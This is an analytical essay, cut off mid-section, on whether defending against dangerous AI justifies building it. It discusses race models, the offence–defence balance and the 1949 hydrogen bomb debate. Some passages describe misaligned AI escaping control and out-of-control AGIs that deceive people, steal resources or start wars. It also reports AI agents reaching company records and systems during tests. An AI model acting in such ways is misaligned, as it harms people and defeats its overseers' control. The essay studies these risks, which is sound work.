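# Whether defending against dangerous AI requires building it first

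## The argument for building what one fears

Companies that develop the most capable AI systems, and some of the governments behind them, often justify their work as defence. They argue that criminals, hostile states or AI systems that have escaped human control will eventually use dangerous AI, and that only a system of equal or greater strength can stop them. A company that fears a certain kind of AI therefore sets out to build it. American scientists and officials had much the same argument in 1949 over whether to develop a hydrogen bomb before the Soviet Union did.

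Never creating a capability seems the surest way to keep it from attackers, since nobody can steal or copy something that does not exist. A developer who builds it anyway gives up that protection and has to get something better in return.

One strategy is denial, which means keeping a dangerous capability from attackers by not building it, guarding it closely or restricting the chips that others would need. The other is outmatching, which means staying safe by having systems at least as capable as the attackers'. A company can pursue both by training a powerful model and then guarding it closely. The two strategies still conflict, because every system a developer builds to outmatch attackers is one more system to keep from them.

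A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers (or parameters) that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the weights, and their models are called open-weight models. Others keep the weights private and offer the model as a service with safeguards, meaning refusals, filters and limits on who gets access.

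Proliferation is the spread of a capability to more actors through copying, theft, release, independent development or distillation. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs so that it acquires part of the stronger model's ability. Chris Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US House subcommittee that distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI support, so he speaks for an industry with a stake in the matter.

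### The premises

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Attackers will get the capability anyway, whether or not a careful builder develops it.
2. Defending against the capability takes a system at least as strong.
3. A careful builder who goes ahead adds more safety than danger.

Therefore a careful builder should go ahead. If any of the three premises is false, building the system may still earn money or advance medicine, but the argument from defence no longer supports it.

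The claim that attackers will get there anyway resembles what philosophers call a replaceability argument, which holds that refusing to build something changes little because someone else will build it. Computer security offers decent evidence for the claim. Meserole traced a steady series of results from several groups. In 2024 an AI agent in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found and patched a flaw in the widely used database SQLite. In 2025 researchers at Berkeley found 15 previously unknown flaws using the leading models of the day, and Google's Big Sleep agent found roughly 20 more that summer. By April 2026 a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved a complex cyber range, a simulated computer network on which researchers test attacks. When so many groups develop similar abilities at nearly the same time, one developer's refusal to build seems unlikely to prevent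 much.

But the trend consists largely of what frontier developers built, or of what others did with their models, so it cannot show how far attackers would have got if those developers had stopped. Distillation makes this problem worse, since an attacker who trains on a careful builder's outputs has obtained the capability because of the builder. Even if attackers would reach a capability "anyway", it matters whether they would reach it five weeks later without the builder's help or five years later.

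Whether defending against a dangerous AI system requires one at least as strong depends partly on the offence–defence balance, meaning the resources attackers need to overcome a given investment in defence. A defender may need every advantage of a stronger system if attacking takes few resources, but may need only a weaker system, or none, if defending takes few.

OpenAI and Anthropic each began with some version of the claim that a safety-minded developer should be at the frontier of AI development. The claim holds only if the developer is in fact careful and its care reduces the danger more than its work adds to it. Thieves may steal the weights, the system may cause harm through misuse or by acting outside its makers' control, and rivals who see the project may speed up. Scholars of international relations call this last problem the security dilemma. Even when nobody means any harm, one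 side's steps to protect itself can make others feel less safe, so they arm too.

A little arithmetic shows how the premises lean on each other. Let *p* be the chance that attackers get the capability if the careful builder abstains, and *q* the chance if it builds. Let *L* be the damage that attackers with the capability would do to an undefended world. Defenders can prevent a share *a* of that damage without a matching system and a share *b* with one. Finally, let *h* be the expected harm that the builder's system does in other ways, for instance by accident. Building lowers the total expected harm only if

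*p*(1 − *a*)*L* − *q*(1 − *b*)*L* > *h*

In an invented example, attackers have a 90% chance of getting the capability if the builder abstains and are certain to get it if the builder goes ahead. Ordinary defences stop 20% of the damage, a matching system stops 60%, and *L* is 100. The expected damage is then 72 if the builder abstains and 40 plus *h*, the system's own expected harm, if it builds, so building is worthwhile as long as *h* is below 32. If ordinary defences stopped half the damage instead, *h* would have to be below 5. With the original defences but only a 40% chance of attackers getting the capability if the builder abstains, abstaining leads to expected damage of 32, so building would be worse even if *h* were zero.

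Nobody has good estimates of these quantities for AI. Still, the inequality implies that showing a stronger system helps defenders (that *b* is larger than *a*) does not settle whether to build it.

### What "staying ahead" can mean

People who make this argument tend to say that defenders must stay ahead of attackers. That can mean at least three things, only one of which requires building stronger systems indefinitely.

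Being ahead can mean that the defenders' best system is capable enough to beat the attackers' best system. Safety then depends on keeping that lead, so defenders have to improve each time attackers do, and there is no level at which they can stop.

It can also mean being earlier, so that defenders have a capability for some time before attackers do. Defenders can use those months to find and repair flaws in important software, and once the repairs are in place it matters less that attackers have caught up. Meserole advised Congress to make sure that defenders can use advanced cyber capabilities first. The head start has to be long enough for the repairs, though, and hospitals and water utilities are slow to install patches. If each new generation of models also uncovers new flaws, defenders will want a new head start every time, and being earlier will start to resemble being more capable.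 How far that happens depends on the supply of undiscovered flaws in software.

Defenders whose models are no stronger than the attackers' may still come out ahead if they use them in more places and give them more access to the systems that need protecting. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute about joint work with the National Cyber Security Centre, presents hardening systems and detecting threats as work that AI can speed up. A defender can inspect its own source code and network logs, which an outsider usually cannot, and that advantage does not depend on having the world's best model.

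Attackers can also have the advantage in deploying AI, and Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks that for now they do. Alexander Martin (2026) reported his argument, made in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's tool gets a clear signal of success when the exploit works or the malware contacts its operator, and such signals make the work easier to automate. Defensive work often has no clear moment of success. It also takes place on live systems, so a person has to weigh each step and answer for it, because a bad patch can cut off a company's remote access and a bad firewall rule can halt its business.

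If Chismon is right, a defender could own a model as strong as the attacker's and still fall behind. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes, which would help somewhat, but someone would still have to take responsibility when the payroll system goes down. His reasoning suggests that at least part of the remedy lies in testing, procedures and authority to act.

### The case for matching dangerous systems

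Much of the more careful thinking on the subject concerns misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, rather than human hackers. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) introduced an influential idea about how people might compete with such systems. The name comes from a proof in game theory about symmetrical games in which an extra move can never hurt a player. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that same strategy. Both players would be sure to win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy.

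Christiano applied this idea to competition with AI. He assumes that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use a comparable strategy and gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, so that people can decide later how to use it. If misaligned systems started with 1% of the world's resources and people with trustworthy AI held the other 99%, people should expect to keep about 99% of the influence. Humans would need AI that is on their side and about as competent as the misaligned kind, but it wouldn't have to be the strongest system. This supports outmatching in the modest form of parity, but gives much less support to a developer who wants to push the frontier forward before anyone knows how to make such a system trustworthy.

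In the discussion beneath the post, the researcher Wei Dai doubted that people could copy the strategy. He argued that an AI under its user's control will defer to the user's mistakes, while a misaligned one won't and can exploit them. Some strategies may also be too complex for people to understand. Christiano answered that he meant an AI with a broad goal, such as gaining flexible influence for its user, rather than one that follows narrow instructions. He did concede that people may hand their resources to a misaligned system because it seemed a good idea at the time. Neither man changed his position much. The exchange matters here because the defender's AI has to be both safe and competitive, and a developer under time pressure may build one that is competitive but not safe.

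Christiano's idea concerns what people could do once they had such AI. In *Racing through a minefield*, Holden Karnofsky (2022), who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered the earlier decision facing a developer who is close to building a powerful system and does not know how safe it is. Developers in this race all want to be in front, but one that moves too fast may set off a mine that endangers everyone. Karnofsky divided developers into cautious and incautious ones. The hope is that at any given time the cautious ones together have enough power to contain the others, by stopping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems from causing a catastrophe. If the cautious abstained from AI altogether, the incautious would probably end up with the more powerful systems. This is the central argument for building, and it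 is hard to dismiss if one accepts that some incautious developer will persist.

Karnofsky also explained how a safe system would protect people from a dangerous one. If people widely used AI to find and patch security holes, an equally strong hostile system would have fewer left to find. Misaligned systems would also have more trouble earning money and winning allies if they had to compete with safe ones. He called this defensive deployment, and said developers should hold a system back while it might cause a catastrophe and deploy it urgently once they are confident that it will not.

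It was also one of six items, alongside research on making AI safe, assessment of the threat, agreements to avoid races, selective sharing of information, and worldwide monitoring for dangerous projects. Several of these aim to keep people from building or obtaining dangerous AI. He warned that hackers who obtained a model's weights would in effect have stolen the model, and that impressive results could spur incautious developers to race harder. He also gave reason to doubt the confidence that his condition requires, writing that developers will find it easy to lean towards the thought "My systems are safer than others'; I should go for it." Developers who quote the essay in support of building quickly therefore have to omit much of what it says.

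Karnofsky had joined Anthropic by 2025. In an interview with Robert Wiblin that year, he rejected the common picture of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every developer wants to slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right that many developers do not want to slow down, dangerous AI is more likely to arrive whatever one company does, and agreements to avoid a race will be harder to reach. Those developers also could not justify racing by saying that competition forces them to.

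Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who wrote in 2022 about defending the world against out-of-control AGIs, thought the contest was less even than Christiano did. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds.) In a passage from his introductory series on AGI safety that Max Ra quoted in a comment, Byrnes writes that out-of-control AGIs have advantages that good ones lack. They can steal resources, deceive people and institutions, and start wars or pandemics. They also don't have to coordinate many people who want different things. A defender's AI, by contrast, answers to owners who have to obey the law.

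Byrnes's list of advantages counts heavily against the idea that good AI will cancel out bad AI as long as there is about the same amount of each. If parity is not enough, defenders may need a wide margin, which is the most demanding kind of outmatching and an argument for building more. Or it may be that no margin a law-abiding developer could plausibly reach would be enough, in which case the world should put its effort into preventing out-of-control systems from existing. The list does not settle which of these conclusions is right.

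The argument has taken a blunter form in American politics. One piece of advocacy from 2026 calls for "defensive overmatch", in which vetted teams at agencies, hospitals, banks and utilities would use capable AI models to attack their own systems continuously and find the weak points before an enemy does. It argues that an American slowdown would not slow China. Its main evidence is an episode in which AI agents from Cathedral, a small American startup, reached internal records at Anthropic through other companies' software. Anthropic disputes Cathedral's framing and says the agents never reached its model weights, source code or users' conversations.

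This is advocacy, and it makes the threat vivid while passing quickly over the dangers of building. It is also odd support for ever stronger models, because its practical proposals (vetted testers, legal protection for good-faith research, deadlines for repairs) are mostly about deploying AI better, and a startup with a small budget got in through a secondary entry point that its owner could have closed without AI.

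### Defences that need no matching system

In the summer of 2026, as Martin noted, AI models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were putting through security tests got into real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. Changing an exposed password prevents its reuse, however skilled the intruder. Chismon concluded that organisations cannot wait for AI to protect them and should keep improving their security "the traditional way".

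Meserole, who represents companies that sell frontier models, agrees with part of this. He told Congress that securing AI systems rests largely on familiar practices: layered defences, access limits, test attacks and constant monitoring. The point is at least as strong outside computing. A company that checks orders for synthetic DNA before shipping them can block a dangerous sequence without knowing whether a person or an AI designed it.

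Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that good passwords don't fix a software flaw nobody knows about, and that a strong model may be the quickest way to find it. Small operators have also tacitly relied on being unattractive targets. Meserole expects that to change as AI reduces the effort needed to attack a rural water plant with outdated equipment. Such a plant has neglected the traditional measures for years, usually for lack of money and staff, so an AI tool that did the work could be a more realistic plan than telling the plant to catch up. Tests could show whether that tool has to be a frontier model or whether last year's would do, and the answer will probably differ from one kind of attack to another.

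So far, cyberattacks have not risen as much as people warned. According to Martin, by late September 2026 software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but there had been no comparable rise in attacks. The patches may be working, or attackers may just be slow to take up new tools, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

### Four questions for any case

Showing how often the premises hold takes evidence as well as argument. Several times since 1949, a government or a company has built a dangerous capability in the name of defence, and each case can be examined to see whether the premises held. Hindsight can mislead here, because the decision-makers knew less about their rivals than historians do, and a reasonable decision can turn out badly.

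1. *Was the threat coming anyway?* The best evidence is a rival programme that was already under way and did not depend on the builder's work. The length of the delay matters too, since a few extra years might have allowed time for other defences or for an agreement.
2. *Did defence need the same capability?* A new weapon or model may have done something for defenders that existing means could not. It may also have merely been the most impressive of several options.
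3. *Did building it speed up rivals?* They may have learned from the builder's results that the thing was possible, copied part of the method, or won larger budgets at home by pointing to the builder's lead.
4. *Did the capability reach attackers, or cause harm itself?* Theft, leaks and distillation fall under this question, and so do accidents and any damage that a system does while it is still in its maker's hands.

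## What formal models of technology races predict

Whether a careful builder spurs its rivals on depends largely on the rivals' incentives, which researchers have studied with small mathematical models. The models are useful because anyone who uses them to argue "better us than them" has to state how far ahead "we" must be and how "they" will respond. They cannot forecast what any real company will do.

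### Skimping on safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner switches on its AI, so the losers' precautions do nothing to prevent a disaster.

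The spread μ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. A team can take the lead by taking risks if μ is small, but if μ is large, the teams differ so much in ability that a weak one gains little by dropping its precautions.

The model also includes enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. When *e* is 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

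Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Under this assumption, all the teams face the same choice, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a level of safety that no team would want to leave while the others stick to it.

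Let one of the *n* teams trim its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning, as opposed to watching a rival win, is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ on average. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. At the equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

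*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*ne*)

If μ/(*ne*) is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*ne*), which rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. Extra teams raise the risk because each team becomes less likely to win, and a team that will probably lose anyway gives up little by being reckless.

### Adding a careful leader

An example invented for this report shows what this means for a developer that joins a race to make it safer. If μ and *e* are both 1, two racers each choose *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If a third racer of the same kind joins, all three lower *s* to 1/3, and the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

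A careful builder will object that it would not race like the others. Suppose, then, that the third team always keeps *s* at 1 and has a head start of 0.5 on top of its capability. It gives up 0.5 more for safety than the racers do, and the head start exactly offsets this, so all three teams are equally likely to win. The careful team wins a third of the time and causes no disaster. The racers win the other two-thirds, and half of their wins end in disaster. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 33%, which looks like a good reason to join.

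But the racers have not yet reacted. Each now wins only a third of the time instead of half, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. At *s* = 0.5, trimming safety by ε gains a racer 0.5ε and costs it only ε/3. Both therefore keep trimming until the gain and the cost are equal again. With these numbers that happens when

*s* = 1/2 − (1/2 + *s*)³/6

which gives *s* ≈ 0.385. The careful team now wins only 23% of the time, and the chance of disaster is back up to about 47%. Almost all of the benefit has gone.

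The same calculation for other head starts gives these results, against a 50% chance of disaster with no careful team:

| Careful team's head start | Disaster if the racers don't react | Racers' safety after they react | Disaster after they react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 0.481 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.385 | 47% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.275 | 29% |

A head start of 1 is very large, equal to the whole gap between the weakest and strongest racers the model allows. With that lead, the careful team does real good, even though the racers' reaction cancels about half of the improvement. With no head start, it achieves practically nothing. The model therefore gives some support to a careful developer that is far ahead, but very little to one that is merely competitive.

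The result also depends on the racers hating to lose to the careful team as much as they hate to lose to each other. If they minded less, they would cut fewer corners. Halving the enmity between the original two racers gives *s* = 1/(2 × 0.5) = 1, so both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero without anyone new joining. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. However, a careful builder can't make its rivals get along on its own, whereas it can join a race without their cooperation.

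### What rivals know about each other

In this model, better information makes a race more dangerous. If each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others', it chooses a safety level *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams therefore take more precautions than weaker ones. In the two-racer example, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%.

If every team knows every capability, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to 1. The example gives 67% here too, but the two cases differ when ability matters more. With μ at 4, the chance of disaster is zero if teams don't know any capabilities, even their own, about 8% if they know only their own and about 23% if everything is public. The risk is higher with public capabilities because a reckless winner can emerge whenever the two teams are close, which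 happens more often than both teams being weak, the condition required when capabilities are private.

The public case provides these models' best argument for outmatching. The size of the leader's lead determines how safe it can be, and a lead larger than *e* allows complete safety. Below that threshold, any gain by a rival reduces the leader's precautions.

Armstrong's team assumed that the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built a version for two states that allows for it. With *k* standing for capability minus safety, state 1 wins with probability

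exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a small lead turns into victory. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows without limit the model approaches the earlier one. If two equally capable states know they are equal and their enmity is 1, the formula implies that their safety is 2/*m*. They take every precaution when *m* is 2, half when it is 4 and a fifth when it is 10.

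Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. Under openness, some states learn that they are too far apart to bother competing, which lowers the risk, while others learn that they are nearly level, which raises it. In their main simulation, openness was safer until decisiveness (*m*) reached about 6, and secrecy was safer above that. They take this as a warning against hype, because a government that wrongly believes a small lead will be decisive has a reason to drop its precautions.

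One case Emery-Xu's team uses to illustrate its model is the missile race of the late 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected hundreds of Soviet missiles as early as 1959. The United States built rapidly to catch up, then learned in 1961 that it was ahead, with 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The episode doesn't test the model, because the team picked cases that show the model's forces at work, and bad intelligence alone could explain what happened. But it clearly shows a state arming against a threat that was not coming as soon as it feared.

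In another version of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care and still suffers from the other's carelessness. AI looks more like this version, since a company that comes second still releases its model. Even a careful developer that always came first could be harmed by what the others deploy.

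### When safety research buys speed

The models described so far give each team a single choice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time and decide each period whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. A state that deploys also chooses between the most powerful version it can manage and a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. The danger disappears at the highest level of knowledge, so a state benefits from waiting if its rival waits too.

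In this model, racing can offset the benefit of safety research, which a careful builder usually counts as a pure gain. Making the powerful version safer reduces the danger of each deployment, but may also lead states to deploy it when they would otherwise have held back. Economists call this risk compensation, as when a driver goes faster because the car has better brakes.

The 2022 draft gives a numerical example in which enmity is fairly low (0.3) and one state is ahead. If deploying the powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20%, both states wait. Between about 17% and 20%, only the state that is behind waits. Below about 17%, both deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage. A safety improvement that moves the risk from just above 17% to just below it therefore raises the overall chance of disaster. Further improvements lower it again, because both states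 are already deploying.

Whether safety research backfires depends on whether developers are showing restraint that it could undo. If Karnofsky is right that many AI developers have no wish to slow down, there is little restraint to undo, and making their systems safer is a clear benefit. Stafford and colleagues found the same for bitter rivals, who tend to deploy their most powerful versions anyway. The research can backfire when a developer or its rivals are cautious because they don't yet know how to make a system safe enough to sell.

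The model also casts doubt on whether a long lead makes a race safer. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, stays out of the race unless it catches up. But a hostile laggard whose inferior technology has a decent chance of working will gamble on it. The race becomes safer if that laggard catches up, because it can then get the same performance with less risk. In the earlier model, with capabilities public, a wider gap always made the leader safer. The results differ because in this model a trailing state can deploy crude technology and still win.

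Leaders may respond by deploying early to end the race before the laggard does something worse. This reasoning resembles the argument for building dangerous AI first to defend against it, and rushing adds to the danger even when the fear is well founded.

### When building for defence alarms others

In these models, enmity is just a number the modeler chooses. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) examines what makes the security dilemma severe or mild.

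A person can usually become safer without threatening anyone, for example by putting bars on the windows, but states often cannot. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but a navy big enough to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut them off from their colonies. Germans noticed this about the British fleet, while the British tended to overlook it.

How much states alarm one another depends first on how much each would lose by trusting another that then cheated. A state that could absorb the loss can wait to see what others do before it arms, but one that a single blow could destroy has to react to the first ambiguous sign. Jervis's example is the dispute over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead and advocates thought it couldn't.

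The dilemma is also milder when defending is easier than attacking, because a state can then match a rival's build-up cheaply. It is milder too when states can tell defensive equipment from offensive, because a state can then show that it means no harm by buying only the defensive kind. States are worst off when attacking is easier and they can't tell the two kinds of equipment apart.

A software patch protects its user and threatens no one, but the AI model that found the flaw could also find a way into a rival government's networks. The model's owner may sincerely intend to use it only for repairs, but the rival cannot see the owner's intentions. This suggests that defenders could cause less alarm by sharing the patches widely, though people will still worry about the model that produced them.

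A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes in a footnote, shows how the reasoning can go wrong. It considered a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and listed three possibilities: only Britain would build, only Russia would build, or both would. Among these, building looked better for Britain. The memorandum never mentioned that neither side might build, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. The claim that attackers will get a capability anyway leaves out the same possibility, which is reasonable if there is good evidence that the rival is already developing the capability.

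### When more investment helps the attacker, and when it stops

A race that nobody can stop might still end well if defence eventually gains more from it than attack does. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when both sides of a conflict increase their investment in the same proportion.

Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the offence–defence balance, often treated as a fixed ratio, can change as both sides spend more. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, $6 million will not necessarily beat $2 million. A wall along half a border gives little protection because an attacker can walk round the end, so doubling its length to close the gap much more than doubles its value. France stopped its Maginot Line short of the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and the German army took advantage of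 that in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, the defence might have done notably better.

A model of attacks on software flaws that defenders haven't found shows the same pattern, with extra investment helping attackers at first and defenders later. To see why, suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders search it separately with equal effort, and the defenders patch every flaw they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws that they found and the defenders missed.

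If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10% of them, attackers find 10, of which defenders will on average have patched one, so nine are usable. If better tools let each side find half, 25 are usable. If each side finds 90%, the number drops back to nine, because defenders have missed only 10. So as both sides improve equally, the program becomes much more dangerous and then safer again.

This gives some support to advocates of building, since it implies that a world partway through such a change may be at its most exposed and that stopping there would be a mistake. Advocates of slowing down can use the same curve to argue against starting to climb it before defenders are ready. Which side is right depends on where today's software lies on the curve, which the model does not establish.

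The outcome also depends on whether defenders patch the flaws they find. If they fix only half, the numbers of usable flaws in the example become roughly 10, 38 and 50, which keep rising and never turn in the defenders' favour. This may be the more realistic version for a hospital or water utility that installs updates months late. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the argument to such "trailing-edge" organisations and warns that AI could produce far more attacks by replacing scarce human labour.

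The assumption that the two sides search separately is another simplification. Two sides running similar AI models would tend to find the same flaws, which favours whichever side looks first. New software also introduces new flaws, so the defenders may have to start searching again each time a company rewrites its product.

### What the models leave out

In the worked example, rivals gain nothing from the careful leader's work. In practice, research spills over to them through papers, departing staff, distillation or the demonstration that something is possible. If the racers gain as much capability from the leader's work as the leader does, its head start disappears and the result is the one in the first row of the table, where the careful team has achieved almost nothing.

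Theft has the same effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two, but acknowledge that their model leaves out spying. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports a related argument by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord argued that even security like that of Los Alamos, where the United States designed the bomb, would let key ideas leak, so rival teams would remain close behind and leave little time for safety research. A developer that plans to use its lead for safety work at the last moment may therefore have no lead by then.

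Other omissions make building look worse than it is. In Armstrong's model, a careful team can prevent a disaster only by winning the race. It cannot patch anyone's software, warn anyone or help contain a reckless team's AI, so the model excludes Karnofsky's defensive deployment. It also excludes ordinary defences. The model can therefore show whether a careful builder makes the race safer, but not whether that builder's AI would protect people from other teams' AIs.

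AI competition may lack the clear end point that a race has. Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. If coming first brings a few months of extra sales rather than lasting dominance, then enmity and decisiveness are both lower than the alarming examples assume, and so is the danger. People who expect the first very powerful system to decide the whole competition will set both values near their maximum, and much of the disagreement about AI races is about whether that expectation is right.

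Developers also interact repeatedly, releasing new models every few months and watching what the others do, whereas the teams in Armstrong's model choose only once. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Jervis notes that this no longer holds if the game repeats indefinitely, because a player can then respond to how the other has behaved. But repetition only helps if each player can see what the other did, and precautions inside a company are hard to see from outside.

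Some players may not enter the race. Most states, for example, have never had a nuclear weapons programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states that are in the race from the start, with their budgets already set, and suggest that a richer model would let a state decide whether competing is worth the money.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions both sides keep to the bargain because breaking it would leave them worse off, so it requires neither goodwill nor outside enforcement. When the rewards of coming first are high, however, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too wide nor too narrow.

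## The hydrogen bomb decision, 1949–1950

The United States began building the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. The fear was reasonable, since physicists in several countries had realised by 1941 that a bomb was feasible. But Germany decided in 1942 not to make a serious attempt. According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British atomic scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that the Germans would not get a bomb, though they made little effort to tell their American colleagues. American intelligence had reached the same conclusion by late 1944, but the project continued, with Japan as the target.

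The Soviet Union ran only a small bomb project during the war. In May 1945 its leaders asked for just 400 more people for the main laboratory, the historian David Holloway said in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's first priority. He told Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, to "ask for whatever you like," according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), which drew on Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining and construction.

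The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. It copied the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed to Soviet intelligence. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without stolen plans, but more slowly.

The threat of a German atomic bomb justified building the American one. Germany was not going to build a bomb, though nobody could have been sure of that in 1941. The American use of the bomb then pushed the Soviet Union into a crash programme, and spies gave the Soviets a design to copy.

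### The committee's advice

The Soviet test shocked Washington, although most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years to build a bomb, and they took just over four. Herbert York, a physicist who later ran the weapons laboratory at Livermore, thought many officials had forgotten the prediction or never heard it (*The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1975).

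Some of those officials wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb, which they called the Super. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to start fusion, the joining of light atoms such as deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Deuterium was cheap and a designer could keep adding more, so the size of the explosion had no obvious upper limit.

On 5 October 1949 Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, according to Time's *The Atom*. The commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Eight of the committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October.

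The General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended producing more uranium and plutonium, developing atomic bombs suited to the battlefield, and researching "boosting", which uses a little fusion to make an atomic bomb more efficient. It gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years if scientists pursued it hard. But all eight members opposed an all-out effort to build it, and they explained why in two annexes.

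Oppenheimer and five others signed the majority annex, which recommended that the United States commit unconditionally to not building the Super. They expected such a bomb to devastate 20 to 100 times the area an atomic bomb could, and feared that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They answered the objection that the Soviet Union might build one anyway by arguing that an American effort would not deter the Russians from trying, and that if the Russians used a Super, reprisals with America's large stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective".

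This last claim matters most for the argument from defence because, if it is true, a country can counter a dangerous weapon without having an equal one. The claim is plausible as far as deterrence goes, since a government that expects to lose its main cities has little reason to care which kind of bomb destroys them.

The claim is weaker when applied to fighting a war. Holloway described a later study at the Russian weapons laboratory, which concluded that America's roughly 1,000 atomic bombs of 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union. By 1957, with hydrogen bombs and perhaps 5,000 weapons in all, the United States could have turned the country into a radioactive desert. Part of that change came from the larger number of weapons, but much of it came from the hydrogen bomb.

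Few of the people weighing the claim could check it. George Kennan, the State Department's senior adviser on the policy question, never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books.

Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed the minority annex. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but unlike the majority they wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors. The committee had concluded that only a real explosion could show whether a design worked, and Fermi and Rabi expected American instruments to detect a foreign test. The United States had just detected the Soviet atomic test that way, while Moscow was still keeping it secret. They also thought the United States could retaliate with its atomic stockpile if a country broke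 the pledge.

In 1954 a lawyer asked Oppenheimer whether he and the rest of the majority had opposed only a crash programme. He answered that they had opposed the programme itself, but added that they had told the commission this could not be permanent. Time's *National Affairs* printed the exchange.

### The case for going ahead

Three of the five commissioners agreed with the committee, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*. The commission normally settled such matters itself after consulting the Defense Department, but this time it referred the question to President Truman in a memorandum published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*.

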